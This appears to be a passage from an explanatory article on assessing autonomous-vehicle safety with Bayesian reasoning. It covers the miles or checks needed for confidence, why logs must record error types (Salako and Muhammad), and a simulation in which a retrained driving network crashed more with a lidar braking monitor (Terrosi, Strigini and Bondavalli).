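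Suppose the car must have fewer than 1.09 fatal failures per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers. Without prior evidence, a developer needs 275 million miles without a fatality to show this with 95% confidence. Now suppose assessors were already 90% confident that the car's fatality rate is a hundredth of this limit, and the only alternative they considered was a rate just above the limit. Reaching 95% confidence means raising the odds in the car's favour from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a fatality.

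The saving depends on the prior confidence. At 50%, the same formula requires 273 million miles, almost as many as with no prior evidence. A single fatality raises the requirement from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles if the lowest fatality rate that assessors consider possible is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. On the pessimistic view, a truly safe car would almost never have a fatality, so even one counts heavily against the claim.

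These figures are for a finished car in unchanging conditions, so they are not directly comparable with Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles.

### What the logs must record

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) applies the same approach to the checker's individual decisions. Each time the checker runs, it either allows the doer's proposal or intervenes. Salako and Muhammad compare this decision with the correct one. They call the unknown probability of a needless intervention P and that of a missed hazard Q, and their claims concern the sum P + Q.

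If the checker allows a proposal, the log usually records what happened next. If the checker intervenes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the intervention, because a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary. Salako and Muhammad assume that these judgements are correct.

In the example, an assessor starts out 90% confident that P + Q is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per check. Reaching 95% confidence in a limit a hundred times higher takes about 69 million checks without an error, or less than 2,000 hours at ten checks a second. The number of checks matches the earlier figure for miles because the example is adapted from the same scenario.

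However, dangerous proposals are so rare that a checker could miss all of them and still easily meet this limit. With one dangerous proposal in 10,000 hours, a checker that never intervened would be wrong in only about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ of its checks. Even the stricter starting target of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would let a checker miss about 4% of dangerous proposals. Developers therefore need a limit on Q as well as on the sum.

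Salako and Muhammad's main result concerns logs that record an error but not its type. As long as there are no errors, the missing detail makes no difference. After one error, it makes a large one. Suppose the error follows about 9 × 10¹¹ correct checks, or 25 million hours. The number of further correct checks needed to restore 95% confidence depends on what the assessor knows:

| What the assessor knows | Further correct checks needed | Hours at ten checks a second |
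|---|---|---|
| An error occurred, type unknown | about 10¹⁰ | about 300,000 |
| The type of the error, and that neither type can be rarer than 10⁻¹⁵ per check | about 10¹³ | about 280 million |
| The type of the error, and only a minimum for both types together | no number is enough | none |

An assessor who knows an error's type has more reason for doubt than one who sees only the total. A good checker's few errors might all have been of the other type, so an error of this type could be strong evidence that the checker is bad. The assessor who sees only the total may regain confidence a thousand times too early. If the log does not record types, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

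The model also treats checks as independent, although consecutive checks are not. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence first rose with the number of error-free checks and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without errors might only mean that conditions had stayed easy. They have not converted errors per check into crashes per mile, and their results apply only between major software updates.

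### Why a new doer needs a new assessment

The Simplex proof holds for any doer as long as the proof's assumptions hold. The remaining crashes occur when an assumption fails, for example when the checker misses an obstacle. The doer determines how often the car gets into such situations.

Suppose a doer makes 100 dangerous proposals in some period. In 90 of them it drives towards a stopped car, which the checker catches 95% of the time. In the other 10 it turns across a cyclist's path, which the checker catches 20% of the time. The checker misses 4.5 of the first kind and 8 of the second, 12.5 in total. After retraining, the doer makes only 10 dangerous proposals involving stopped cars but, because it now turns more aggressively, 20 involving cyclists. Its dangerous proposals have fallen by 70%, but the checker now misses 16.5 of them, about a third more than before.

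Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found this effect in simulation. Their doer was an end-to-end driving network, which they saved at five stages of training. The checker used conventional lidar processing to trigger emergency braking. They drove each version through 2,400 scenarios without the checker, then replayed the recorded runs with it to see which crashes it would have prevented. The results for the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic, were:

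| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the checker | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of crashes that the checker prevented | about 75% | about 58% |
| Crashes per km with the checker | 0.154 | 0.174 |

The fifth version drove more safely alone but less safely with the checker. The largest reversal came with twice the normal number of vehicles, where the fifth version had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the checker. If Terrosi and colleagues had assumed that the checker prevented the same share of crashes as before, they would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km for the fifth version, 39% below the actual rate.

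The simulated car crashed far more often than any real one, so the figures do not carry over to road vehicles. The study also ignored harm from needless interventions, because it let the checker brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. Before those two seconds, the checker raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of time steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, and a car that braked for each would have been almost unusable.

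Terrosi and colleagues say that a safety argument must allow for such reversals, though they do not claim that reversals are common. They conclude that developers must reassess the doer and checker together whenever the doer changes, which takes much more work than testing each part once. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to reuse some of the earlier driving data if assessors can justify a belief about how the failure rates before and after the change are related.
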